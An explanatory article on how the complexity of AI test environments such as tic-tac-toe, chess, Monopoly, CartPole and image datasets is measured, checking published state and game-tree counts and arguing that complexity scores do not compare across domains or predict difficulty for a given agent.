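# How the complexity of AI evaluation environments is measured, and why the scores do not compare across domains

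## Environments, tasks and the difference between complexity and difficulty

Researchers test AI systems in artificial worlds such as board games, simulated machines that need balancing, open game worlds and collections of labelled pictures. Such a world is called an environment, or a domain. A task is what the system has to achieve there, together with a rule for scoring success, and the system under test is the agent. Almost anyone would call tic-tac-toe simpler than chess, but it is much less obvious where a set of handwritten digits belongs on the same scale, or whether there is a single scale at all. Researchers try to settle such comparisons with numerical measures of environment complexity. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, proposed three measures for games, control problems and datasets alike. Applying the same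 measures to such different environments raises the question of whether a score from one kind means the same as a score from another.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts. Two players take turns putting an X or an O in an empty square of a 3×3 board, and the first to fill one of the eight lines with their own mark wins. A state is the complete configuration of the board at one moment, for example X in the centre, O in the top left corner and the other squares empty. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, here marking one of the seven empty squares. The agent's move and the opponent's reply lead to the next state. A reward is a number that tracks how well the agent is doing. A natural choice for tic-tac-toe is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends.

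A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent observes. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a free corner, otherwise any free square" is a complete policy for tic-tac-toe, but a poor one because it ignores the opponent's threats. A sequence of actions is a fixed list, so it cannot react to the opponent. For example, "centre, top left, bottom right" wins only if the opponent stays off that diagonal. The distinction matters later because one way of scoring a task is to count the action sequences that succeed, rather than the good policies.

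### Graphs of states and spaces of features

The standard representation of a game or control problem is a state graph. Each node is a state, and an arrow runs from one node to another if an action, an opponent's move or a chance event can lead from the first state to the second. One node is the starting state, and some nodes are goal states. In tic-tac-toe, the starting state is the empty board. There are nine first moves, but only three are distinct (corner, edge and centre) if rotated or reflected boards count as the same. Counted the same way, there are twelve distinct boards after the opponent's reply. Any path from the empty board to a finished one is a possible game.

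The shape of the graph matters as well as its size, and a count of states does not capture it. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, a 2022 workshop paper by Doctor, Task and colleagues that preceded the fuller one, illustrates this with two small graphs. In the simpler graph, a state consists of five yes-or-no features, all set to "no" at the start, and each action switches one of them to "yes". Several crossing paths lead to the goal, so an agent can take a detour and still reach it. In the more complex graph, a single path leads to each final state, and one wrong choice makes the goal permanently unreachable.

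A collection of pictures has no moves, so it is represented as points in a feature space. Each item in a dataset is a list of values, called features, and each feature is one axis of the space. The Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, is 150 points in a space of four dimensions. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is one point in a space of 784 dimensions. The task is usually to assign each point to a class, such as a species or a digit. Extra features make the space larger, so the same number of points is spread more thinly and their distribution is harder to estimate.

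These two representations have little in common. A state graph covers everything that could happen under the rules of a game, while the points in a feature space are a sample that someone collected. Doctor and colleagues accept that the two need different methods of assessment, but they still want the results to be comparable.

### The test cases

The main environments on which they tried their measures are these:

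- Tic-tac-toe, as described above.
- CartPole in two dimensions: a simulated cart on a track carries a hinged pole, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling.
- CartPole in three dimensions: the cart moves over a floor, the agent can push it in four directions, and loose balls move around in the same space.
- Monopoly: four players roll dice to travel round a board of 40 spaces, buy and trade properties, and collect rent until only one of them is not bankrupt.
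- POGO, a task in Polycraft World, which is a modified version of the game Minecraft: the agent must craft a pogo stick by mining, trading and tapping a tree for rubber, while a rival competes for the same materials.
- MNIST: 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which the agent must identify.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, among them aeroplanes, frogs and trucks.

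MNIST and CIFAR-10 have feature spaces, and the rest have state graphs, although CartPole has one only after its continuous positions and speeds are divided into discrete intervals.

### Where the problem came from

The need to compare such different things arose in a research programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2019) announced the programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), in February 2019. DARPA argued that systems able to beat the best humans at chess and Go adapt badly when conditions change. Work began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

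DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), used "novelty" for situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. One example was a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give a subtler example from Monopoly. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, share a colour. Changing both to lime green would have no substantive effect, but changing only Boardwalk would put each property in its own group, so the owner of either could build on it at once.

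DARPA had some teams each build a generator of novelties for one environment, and other teams build agents to cope with those novelties. It planned to use several diverse environments and to test each agent in more than one, but not necessarily in all. Researchers produced a variety of testbeds for novelty in these years. *NovPhy* (2023) lists Monopoly, grid worlds, CartPole and a version of the video game Angry Birds.

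Comparing agents is straightforward within one environment. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that an independent evaluator ran several teams' agents on Monopoly, and that the best was a fairly simple method that looked one step ahead and estimated the value of the resulting state. The same comparison does not work across environments. Suppose one agent loses a tenth of its performance when gravity changes in CartPole, and another loses a fifth when a rule changes in Monopoly. The second agent may be worse, its change may have been harsher, or Monopoly may leave more room for things to go wrong. The teams sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects up to new events, and graded them easy, medium or hard, but a "hard" novelty in CartPole need not be as hard as a "hard" one in Monopoly. DARPA had asked for quantitative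 measures "corresponding to the difficulty imposed on AI systems", and Doctor and colleagues worked on the part of that problem that concerns the environments. Among them, Kejriwal had worked on the Monopoly simulator, Holder on three-dimensional CartPole and Kildebeck on the Polycraft testbed.

### Complexity and difficulty

Complexity is a property of an environment or task, scored by a stated formula. Difficulty is how hard a given agent, or class of agents, finds the task, as shown by its failures or the resources it needs to succeed. Doctor and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, but more narrowly. They use complexity to describe the space of possibilities, and difficulty to mean the challenge that one specific novelty poses within that space.

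An underwater robot described by Wilson, McMahon and Aha illustrates the difference between complexity and difficulty. In the simulator where the robot was developed, every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the state of the world. The open sea is noisier, and many different readings there can correspond to the same state. Software built for the simulator treats each stray reading as a discrepancy and can keep replanning endlessly, so the robot freezes or drifts off course. The developers fixed this by having the software group readings into ranges and treat all readings within a range as the same. The sea was as complex as before, but the task was less difficult because the agent had changed.

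Agents built on language models show the same dependence. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, split a task into an instruction, an environment and a grader, and then altered only the environment. A typical alteration took a folder that a previously successful solution had written to and made it read-only. On one of their three test sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Some of that fall was due to selection, since they kept only alterations that broke a reference solution. But the fall also differed between models on identical tasks in identical environments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 89.4% to 74.2% and GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%, although any score computed from the environment alone would have been the same for both.

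So a complexity score cannot be a difficulty score for every agent at once. It could still predict difficulty on average, as Doctor and colleagues hope, but they do not claim to have shown this. The first open question at the end of their paper is whether tasks in a more complex environment are always more difficult, or more difficult only in expectation.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic complexity

They also divide complexity into intrinsic complexity, which exists whatever agent is under test, and extrinsic complexity, which depends on that agent. Other players count as part of the environment for intrinsic complexity, with the odd consequence that chess has the same set of legal positions against a beginner as against a champion.

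Intrinsic complexity has two components. The "environment space" covers everything in the environment, and the "task solution space" covers the ways of completing a particular task there. A task can be easy in a rich environment or hard in a sparse one, as Doctor and colleagues show by comparing a self-driving car with a game of chess. The car's surroundings may hold thousands of kinds of object, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, but hardly any of that matters if its task is to move forward one metre. If "move forward one metre" is one of the available commands, the task is trivial. A chessboard holds few kinds of object, but beating a strong opponent takes far more computation and strategy.

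The two components can move in opposite directions. Adding a boulder to a maze gives the environment one more kind of object, but if the boulder blocks a wrong turning, it leaves less to search. Going from two paths to ten makes the maze more complex if only one path leads out, but no more challenging if all ten do. A score for the environment that leaves out the task can therefore mislead even before we consider the agent.

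Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent. For example, a rock is an obstacle to a robot vacuum cleaner but hardly one to a bulldozer. Doctor and colleagues list four components of extrinsic complexity: how the agent's performance is scored, what goals there are, what plans the agent could form, and what physical and mental skills it has. The extrinsic and intrinsic categories partly overlap. Paths that end in a goal appear under the extrinsic "goal space", but the intrinsic task solution space also consists of paths that complete the task. Whoever sets the task determines those paths, regardless of which agent attempts it.

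Earlier work mostly focused on the agent. Hernández-Orallo's *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) sorted existing measures by whether they were based on the problem, the search space or the population of solvers, and then approached difficulty through the complexity of the policies. Pereyda and Holder's *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* (2020) scored a task by the smallest description of a policy that reaches each level of performance. Doctor and colleagues use that idea for extrinsic complexity, but object that it leaves out properties an environment has regardless of the agent.

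### Three measures, and why one of them uses logarithms

They propose three measures, each with one question about the environment and another about an agent working in it.

| Measure | Question about the environment | Question about the agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | How big is the space of possibilities? | How long a run of decisions does success take? |
| Sparsity | How thinly is the information spread? | What share of the possible attempts succeeds? |
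| Diversity | How hard is it to summarise the information? | How hard is it to tell good choices from bad ones? |

"Dimensionality" is a slightly misleading name, since for a game it refers to the number of possible positions or possible games, which has little to do with geometric dimensions. The share of attempts that succeed is listed under the agent, but if "attempts" means all possible action sequences, one can in principle count them without running any agent.

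The set of measures changed between the two papers. In the workshop version, Doctor and colleagues called the third measure heterogeneity, gave no worked scores for the test cases, and suggested combining the measures into one final value. The fuller paper, from December 2023, includes the scores and drops the single value, on the grounds that compressing an environment into one number loses information. Dropping it was sensible, but one environment can now score higher than another on size and lower on diversity, and the framework has no rule for deciding which is more complex.

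Dimensionality scores are logarithms because the raw counts of states are unmanageably large. Doctor and colleagues estimate that Monopoly has about 10<sup>80</sup> configurations. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so a thousand states score 3 and a million score 6. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which suits environments made of independent parts. A cart with 100 possible positions and a pole with 100 possible angles make 10,000 combinations, and their scores of 2 each add up to 4.

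The scale is logarithmic. Each extra point means ten times as many states, so an environment that scores 12 has a million times as many as one that scores 6. Doctor and colleagues write that they round logarithms up to the next whole number, but they round their tic-tac-toe scores down. A one-point error would not change the order of tic-tac-toe and Monopoly, but it could reverse the order of two environments of similar size.

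## Counting the positions and possible games of a board game

The oldest measures of a game's complexity are the number of positions that can occur and the number of ways a game can go. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated both for chess while explaining why a machine could not play it perfectly. One way to play perfectly would be to follow every line of play to its end. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game lasts about 40 moves by each side. This gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, lines of play. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need about 10<sup>106</sup> years to choose its first move.

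The other method was to look up the right move in a dictionary of every position. Shannon estimated that the dictionary would need roughly 10<sup>43</sup> entries, using the formula 64! / (32! × (8!)<sup>2</sup> × (2!)<sup>6</sup>), which counts the ways to place a full set of 32 pieces on 64 squares. The divisions remove duplicates, since swapping two white pawns or two empty squares changes nothing. The formula leaves out every position after a capture and includes impossible ones, such as those with a white pawn on White's back row. Both numbers were originally estimates of the resources needed for perfect play, with 10<sup>120</sup> measuring the computation for one method and 10<sup>43</sup> the storage for the other.

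Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, defined the two counts as researchers still use them. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the starting position. Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in a search that tries every move at every turn, just deep enough to establish who wins with perfect play. For example, if White has 30 legal moves in a chess position and Black has 20 replies to each, one of which is always checkmate, a search two turns deep proves that White is lost. The game-tree complexity of that position is therefore 30 × 20 = 600.

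Nobody knows how deep a search from the starting position of chess would have to go. Allis therefore uses an approximation, raising the average number of available moves (the branching factor) to the power of the average game length in plies, where a ply is one turn by one player. For chess this gives 35<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>123</sup>, which is a score of about 123 on the logarithmic scale that Doctor and colleagues use.

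The game tree is larger than the set of positions because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls such positions transpositions. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, but its full tree has 549,946 nodes, so each position appears about a hundred times on average.

### Tic-tac-toe in full

Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty, X or O, so there are at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 boards. Most of these are impossible, for example a board with nine X's. Since the players alternate, the number of X's must equal the number of O's or exceed it by one. Doctor and colleagues use a formula that counts only the boards with the right balance after each ply. After three plies, for example, the board has two X's and one O. The X's can occupy 36 different pairs of squares, and the O can occupy any of the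 7 squares left, which gives 252 boards. The sum over all nine plies is 6,045, or 6,046 with the empty board.

Removing the 568 of those boards on which play continued after the game was over leaves 5,478 legal positions. If rotated and reflected boards count as one, *Learning to Play* gives 765. That is somewhat more than an eighth of 5,478, because a symmetrical board has fewer than eight distinct rotations and reflections.

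| What is counted | Number | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| All ways to fill in the board | 19,683 | 4.29 |
| Boards with the right balance of X's and O's | 6,045 | 3.78 |
| Legal positions | 5,478 | 3.74 |
| Legal positions, ignoring rotations and reflections | 765 | 2.88 |
| Orders in which to fill nine squares | 362,880 | 5.56 |
| Possible games | 255,168 | 5.41 |

Excluding illegal boards that have the right balance of pieces hardly changes the score, but merging symmetrical boards lowers it by 0.86. Allis chose not to merge them. Neither choice is more correct, but two games should be compared only if both follow the same convention. Merging also has a limited effect on larger square boards, since symmetry can still reduce the count by at most a factor of eight.

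Qubic is tic-tac-toe on a 4×4×4 cube. Each of its 64 cells can be empty or hold either player's mark, which gives 3<sup>64</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>30</sup>, arrangements. The ply-by-ply formula reduces this to about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, which has a base-10 logarithm of 29.6. Doctor and colleagues report 3 for tic-tac-toe and 30 for Qubic, so if both scores come from the formula, they rounded the tic-tac-toe score down and the Qubic score up.

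Allis and Doctor et al. both calculate the size of the tic-tac-toe game tree as 9! (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1), or 362,880, which assumes that every game fills the board. They justify this by saying that most games end in a draw, which is true of games between competent players but not of all possible games. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* lists every possible game, with 131,184 wins for the first player, 77,904 for the second and 46,080 draws. The shortest games last five plies, and *An estimation method for game complexity* (Yong and Yong, 2019) gives an average length of 8.25.

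9! overestimates the number of possible games by a factor of only 1.4. The usual shortcut, which assumes a constant branching factor, is less accurate. The number of free squares falls from 9 to 1, which averages 5, and 5<sup>9</sup> is 1,953,125, nearly eight times the number of possible games. An ordinary average is too high, since the constant factor that gives 9! over nine plies is about 4.15. So it is misleading to write the shortcut as a lower bound, as Doctor and colleagues do.

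AI benchmarks still use these shortcuts. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, rates tic-tac-toe partly by a branching factor of 5 and a length of 7 plies, midway between the shortest and the longest game. This gives 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125, which has a base-10 logarithm of 4.89. Using the longest game, 9 plies, would give 5<sup>9</sup> and a logarithm of 6.29. The choice of length therefore changes the logarithm by 1.4, even though tic-tac-toe is small enough to list every possible game.

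### Estimating what nobody can count

For larger games, researchers can find an upper bound by counting a simpler set that contains every legal position. The figure of 3<sup>9</sup> for tic-tac-toe is a bound of this kind. Researchers can then estimate the number of legal positions by drawing boards at random from the larger set and checking what fraction of them is legal.

Allis tested sampling on tic-tac-toe, where the number of legal positions was already known. Ten batches of 1,000 boards gave estimates from 4,920 to 5,983. That is about the spread to expect, because the legal fraction is 0.278 and its standard error in a sample of 1,000 is √(0.278 × 0.722 / 1,000) = 0.0142, or about 280 positions. The average of the ten estimates was 5,479, one away from the true number, but that was luck, as the standard error of the average is about 90. On a logarithmic scale these errors are small,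 since 280 positions are only 0.02 points.

Chess positions are much harder to count. A square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are 13<sup>64</sup>, about 2 × 10<sup>71</sup>, ways to fill the board. Legal positions are so rare among them that a sample of any practical size would contain none. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes how a project begun years earlier avoided this problem. Tromp constructed a set of only 8.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> candidates that still contains every legal position, and numbered them so that drawing a random whole number gives every candidate the same chance of being chosen. Placing pieces one by one at random would favour some kinds of position over others, by an amount that would be hard to work out.

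Tromp and Peter Österlund, who wrote a chess program, then checked two million of these boards. For each one, they had to find a game that leads to it or prove that no such game exists. They found 112,754 legal positions, or 5.6%. After a correction of about 2% for positions that occur more than once in the set, the estimated number of legal positions is (4.82 ± 0.03) × 10<sup>44</sup>, with 95% confidence. Tromp's *On the number of chess positions* gives an earlier estimate of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10<sup>44</sup>, based on half as many boards.

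Published estimates of the state-space complexity of chess differ widely from the best current value, 10<sup>44.7</sup>. Shannon's 10<sup>43</sup> was nearly fifty times too low. Allis correctly called it too low and calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10<sup>52</sup>, but his guess that the true number was close to 10<sup>50</sup> was about 200,000 times too high. *Learning to Play* still gives 10<sup>47</sup>.

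Go has far more positions than chess, but they can be counted exactly. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so the upper bound is 3<sup>361</sup>, about 1.74 × 10<sup>172</sup>. A position is legal if every connected group of stones has an empty point next to it. A computer can check this while building up the board point by point, storing only the colours along the edge of the finished part and which groups there still lack an empty neighbour. It can then count all partial boards that share this information together. Tromp completed the count on 20 January 2016, according to the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld. The result is about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup>, or 1.2% of the upper bound. In chess, a position is legal only if some sequence of moves from the start of the game leads to it. Tromp says in Vice's *After 2500 Years a Chinese Gaming Mystery Is Solved* that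 nobody will ever know the exact number for chess.

Yong and Yong show that random play can also estimate the number of possible games. A computer picks each move at random from the legal ones and multiplies together the number of options it had at each turn. It repeats this for many games and averages the products. In a tic-tac-toe game that ends after five plies, for example, the options were 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, whose product is 15,120. That game comes up with probability 1/15,120 and counts as 15,120 when it does, so it adds 1 to the expected value of the product. Every other possible game also adds 1, so the expected value is the number of possible games. For tic-tac-toe, ten runs of 2,000 random games each gave estimates between 248,988 and 260,562, close to the true 255,168.

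The method gives about 8.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible games for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Allis put the game-tree complexity at 4<sup>36</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, based on averages of 4 options per turn and 36 plies per game in practice. The numbers differ because Allis was estimating the search needed to determine the winner, while Yong and Yong were counting every possible game, including those with bad moves.

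The two counts conflict for Othello. Allis estimates that a search for the winner has 10<sup>58</sup> end points, but Yong and Yong find only about 6.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> possible games, and the search cannot have more end points than there are games. They suspect that Allis did not start with the four centre squares filled. In chess, Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> is based on games of 40 moves and is far below the number of possible games. According to *The longest possible chess game*, a game can last 8,848.5 moves under the current rules, over two hundred times as long.

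### Monopoly, factor by factor

Doctor and colleagues estimate the number of Monopoly positions by multiplying the number of options for each of the main things that can vary, because no one has a set of positions to sample from. This is the most elaborate of their board-game counts.

| What varies | Calculation | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Where the four players are | 40<sup>4</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
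| Who owns each of 28 properties (four players or the Bank) | 5<sup>28</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Cash held by the players and the Bank | 20,000<sup>5</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Whether each property has a mortgage | 2<sup>28</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Buildings on 22 streets (none, one to four houses, or a hotel) | 6<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| All of these multiplied | | 1.1 × 10<sup>73</sup> |

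They then raise the total to about 10<sup>80</sup> to account for minor aspects such as "get out of jail free" cards, but give no calculation for this increase of seven orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the factors wrongly treats them as independent. For example, the calculation lets each of the five holders have any amount of cash up to $20,000, although the whole game contains only about $20,000. If the total is fixed, five holders can divide 20,000 single dollars in 20,004 × 20,003 × 20,002 × 20,001 / 24 ways, or about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which is nearly half a million times fewer than the 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> the calculation allows.

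The properties make an even bigger difference. For a colour group of three streets, the calculation allows (5 × 2 × 6)<sup>3</sup> = 216,000 combinations of owners, mortgages and buildings. Under the standard rules, the Bank's properties have no mortgages, so a street has nine possible states without buildings: one if the Bank owns it, and two, mortgaged or not, for each of four players. That makes 729 combinations for the group. Buildings add only 140 more, because a player must own the whole group free of mortgages and spread the houses evenly, which leaves 35 building patterns for each player. The group therefore has 729 + 140 = 869 possible states. The same reasoning for all 28 properties reduces their part of the total from 1.3 × 10<sup>45</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

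With both corrections, the product falls from 10<sup>73</sup> to about 10<sup>50</sup>. The original product is still a valid upper bound on the combinations it covers. But Doctor and colleagues also assume that players can reach all of these states from the start of the game, and the standard rules make hardly any of them reachable.

The estimate also omits the order of Monopoly's two shuffled decks of 16 cards, which affects the rest of the game. Including the (16!)<sup>2</sup> possible orders, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would bring the corrected total back up to about 10<sup>76</sup>. Whether they should count is debatable, since the players can't see them. *On the complexity of Dark Chinese Chess* (2021), about a game with hidden pieces, recommends counting information sets instead of states. An information set is a group of states that a player cannot tell apart, so two games that differ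 only in the unseen order of the cards would count once. The choice determines whether Monopoly ranks above or below the Polycraft task POGO, which Doctor and colleagues score at 60. Monopoly scores 50 without the decks and 76 with them.

The branching factor for Monopoly has a different problem, because it counts dice rolls instead of players' decisions. Doctor and colleagues set it at 12, for the eleven possible totals of two dice plus the case of a player stuck in jail. With their average game length of 120 turns, the game tree has 12<sup>120</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, end points, more than the 10<sup>123</sup> for chess. But the chess figure is based on the 35 moves a player can choose from, and Monopoly players don't choose their rolls. They decide whether to buy, build, mortgage or trade. Doctor and colleagues mention these decisions but leave them out, arguing that there are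 usually far fewer than 12 in a turn. If each turn offered a single yes-or-no decision and the dice did not count, the tree would have 2<sup>120</sup>, or about 10<sup>36</sup>, end points.

Random events such as dice rolls make a game harder to analyse. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), about a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, explains that this randomness makes the value of a state an average over chance outcomes. This rules out standard methods for skipping parts of the search. A fair measure would need to count chance outcomes and choices separately, because a player can prepare for chance outcomes but can't control them.

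### Do larger counts mean harder games?

Solved games offer a way to check. Allis distinguishes three senses of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play, even if no one knows how to achieve it. Take Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board. It cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but the proof does not show what it is. A weakly solved game has a known strategy that achieves the right result from the starting position. A strongly solved game has one for every legal position.

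The table gives Allis's estimates, with the newer counts for chess and Go. The Connect Four count of 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> comes from *How game complexity affects the playing behavior of synthetic agents* (2018); Allis's estimate was 10<sup>14</sup>. For go-moku, or five in a row on a 15×15 board, Allis gives 3<sup>225</sup> as 10<sup>105</sup>, but 3<sup>225</sup> is about 10<sup>107</sup>.

| Game | Positions (logarithm) | Game tree (logarithm) | Solved |
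|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 30 | 34 | 1980 |
| Connect Four | 12.7 | 21 | 1988 |
| Go-moku | 107 | 70 | 1992 |
| Nine men's morris | 10 | 50 | 1993 |
| Checkers | 18 | 31 | 2007 |
| Othello | 28 | 58 | 2023 |
| Chess | 44.7 | 123 | no |
| Go | 170.3 | 360 | no |

Neither the number of positions nor the number of possible games predicts the order in which games were solved. Go-moku has vastly more positions than checkers but was solved fifteen years earlier. Qubic and Othello have similar numbers of positions but were solved 43 years apart.

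Go-moku and Qubic could be solved because a completed line ends the game immediately. A player who threatens to complete one leaves the opponent almost no choice of reply, and the first player can make a series of such threats until two occur at the same time. A proof has to follow these forced sequences but can ignore nearly all other positions. Othello has no such shortcut because the game normally continues until the board is full. Nine men's morris was solved largely because it is small. Ralph Gasser stored the value of every position in the middle and end of the game and searched only the opening.

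Even without forced sequences, a weak solution needs only part of the tree. The proof needs just one good move for the winning side in each position, although it must cover all the opponent's replies. Allis notes that with the best possible ordering of moves, a search needs to visit only about the square root of the number of end points, which halves the logarithm. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) illustrates the saving on a 6×6 Othello board. Six moves into the game, with ten discs on the board, full enumeration gives 1,632 distinct positions, while the search for a weak solution visited 59.

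Playing strength, as distinct from solvability, did roughly follow the counts when Allis compared programs in 1994. Othello programs were better than any human, checkers programs were close to the world champion, the best chess program ranked somewhere between 100th and 150th in the world, and Go programs were weak club players. But the ranking also reflected the methods of the time, since Allis attributed the weakness of Go programs only partly to the game's size. Human players recognised good and bad shapes that programs did not know, and with about 250 moves available per turn, the programs could not search deeply enough to compensate.

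A game with many positions can still be easy to play perfectly, as Nim shows. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon cited Nim as a game with a simple exact rule. The rule is to write the size of each pile in binary, one below the other, and count the ones in each column. The player to move can win unless every column has an even number of ones. Piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move should take two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column.

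The rule works for any number of piles. Sixty piles of 999 matches allow 1,000<sup>60</sup> = 10<sup>180</sup> positions, nearly five billion times as many as Go, yet a schoolchild who knows the rule can play perfectly with pencil and paper. An agent that does not know the rule might find the game very hard. The state count is the same for both, and it reflects the resources an agent needs only if the agent stores every position, as in Shannon's dictionary.

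*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) measured how much of a game needs a lookup table of correct moves. A language model set every weight in a small neural network from the rules of each game, without training the network. Wherever the network gave a wrong move, a table supplied the right one. Nim needed no table, a reduced Connect Four board needed about 7 entries per thousand positions, and tic-tac-toe needed about 18. For two chess endgames, the only exact version stored an entry for every position. Without that table, the networks found checkmate in one move in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% when they had to play the endgame out.

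These figures are upper limits, since a better set of rules might need a smaller table. For example, Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim in which players may also take equal numbers from two piles, needed 890 entries per thousand, although mathematicians know a short formula for its lost positions.

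## Counting states in control tasks and open game worlds

Chess has a finite number of legal positions, but a cart on a track has infinitely many, because between any two positions there is always another. A simulator stores positions with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, but that number depends more on the computer's arithmetic than on the cart. If a CartPole simulator stores its four variables as 32-bit numbers, it can represent at most 2<sup>128</sup> states, which is a score of 38.5. Switching to 64-bit numbers would double the score to 77 without changing the game. To get a count that relates to balancing a pole, researchers have to divide each variable into intervals, or bins, themselves.

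### Bins, ticks and end points

To adapt the board-game counts to CartPole, Doctor and colleagues had to decide how to divide positions and speeds into bins, how to divide time into steps, and when a game is over. They admit that the choice of bins is "somewhat arbitrary", but suggest that the bins should separate the states that matter for keeping the pole up. They write that the task may become impossible if the cart's position can only be left, middle or right. Bins a thousandth of a unit wide would create many states that no agent needs to tell apart.

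Time has to be divided into steps because a pole keeps falling while the agent decides what to do. Simulators advance the world by a fixed amount of time, called a tick, and then pause until the agent chooses its next push. A tick therefore corresponds to a ply (one player's move) in a board game.

Designers also choose when a CartPole game ends. The game is lost if the pole tips too far, but there is no winning position, so designers usually set a time limit and count the game as won if the pole is still up when time runs out. Without a limit, a game could go on indefinitely, and the game tree would be infinite.

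Doctor and colleagues made these assumptions for the two versions of CartPole:

| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions, one ball |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 100 | 100<sup>2</sup> |
| Cart velocity | 10 | 10<sup>2</sup> |
| Pole angle | 100 | 100<sup>3</sup> |
| Pole angular velocity | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| Ball position | none | 100<sup>3</sup> |
| Ball velocity | none | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| Number of states | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
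| **State-space score** | **6** | **24** |
| Possible pushes | 2 | 4 |
| Longest game, in ticks | 100 | 100 |
| **Game-tree score** | **30.4** | **60.3** |

The number of states is the product of the rows above it. The size of the game tree is the number of action sequences of every length, from 2 sequences of one push and 4 of two pushes up to 2<sup>100</sup> of 100 pushes, which totals 2<sup>101</sup> − 2, or about 10<sup>30.4</sup>. With four possible pushes at each step instead of two, the total is (4<sup>101</sup> − 4)/3, or about 10<sup>60.3</sup>.

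With the average length instead, which Doctor and colleagues put at 50 ticks, the scores would have been about 15 and 30.

### How far the scores move

Making the bins ten times finer for all four variables multiplies the number of states by 10<sup>4</sup>. This raises two-dimensional CartPole's score, the base-10 logarithm of the number of states, from 6 to 10, the same as that of nine men's morris.

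Researchers who needed bins to train agents have generally used coarser ones. *Easy as ABCs* (2024), a comparison of learning algorithms, divides each variable into 10 bins. In *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), researchers searched for the best number of bins for a planning method and found that about 2,000 worked best. They also tried 10,000, as a number someone might have picked without testing. *Truncating Temporal Differences*, a study of a faster learning rule, uses a division into 162 "boxes" that Barto, Sutton and Anderson introduced in 1983.

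| Division of two-dimensional CartPole | States | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes from 1983, in *Truncating Temporal Differences* | 162 | 2.2 |
| Best number in *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* | about 2,000 | 3.3 |
| *Easy as ABCs* | 10,000 | 4 |
| Doctor and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| The same with bins ten times finer | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10 |

The 162 boxes divide the cart's position into only left, middle and right. By the end of training, the agents still kept the pole up for more than 130,000 steps on average, or about 43 minutes at 0.02 seconds per step. The boxes worked because Barto and his co-authors put the detail where it was needed. They divided the pole's angle into six intervals, with the narrowest covering a single degree on either side of upright.

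Tic-tac-toe scores 3.7, so CartPole has fewer states than tic-tac-toe if its states are counted with the 1983 boxes and more if they are counted with ten bins per variable, and both counts are correct.

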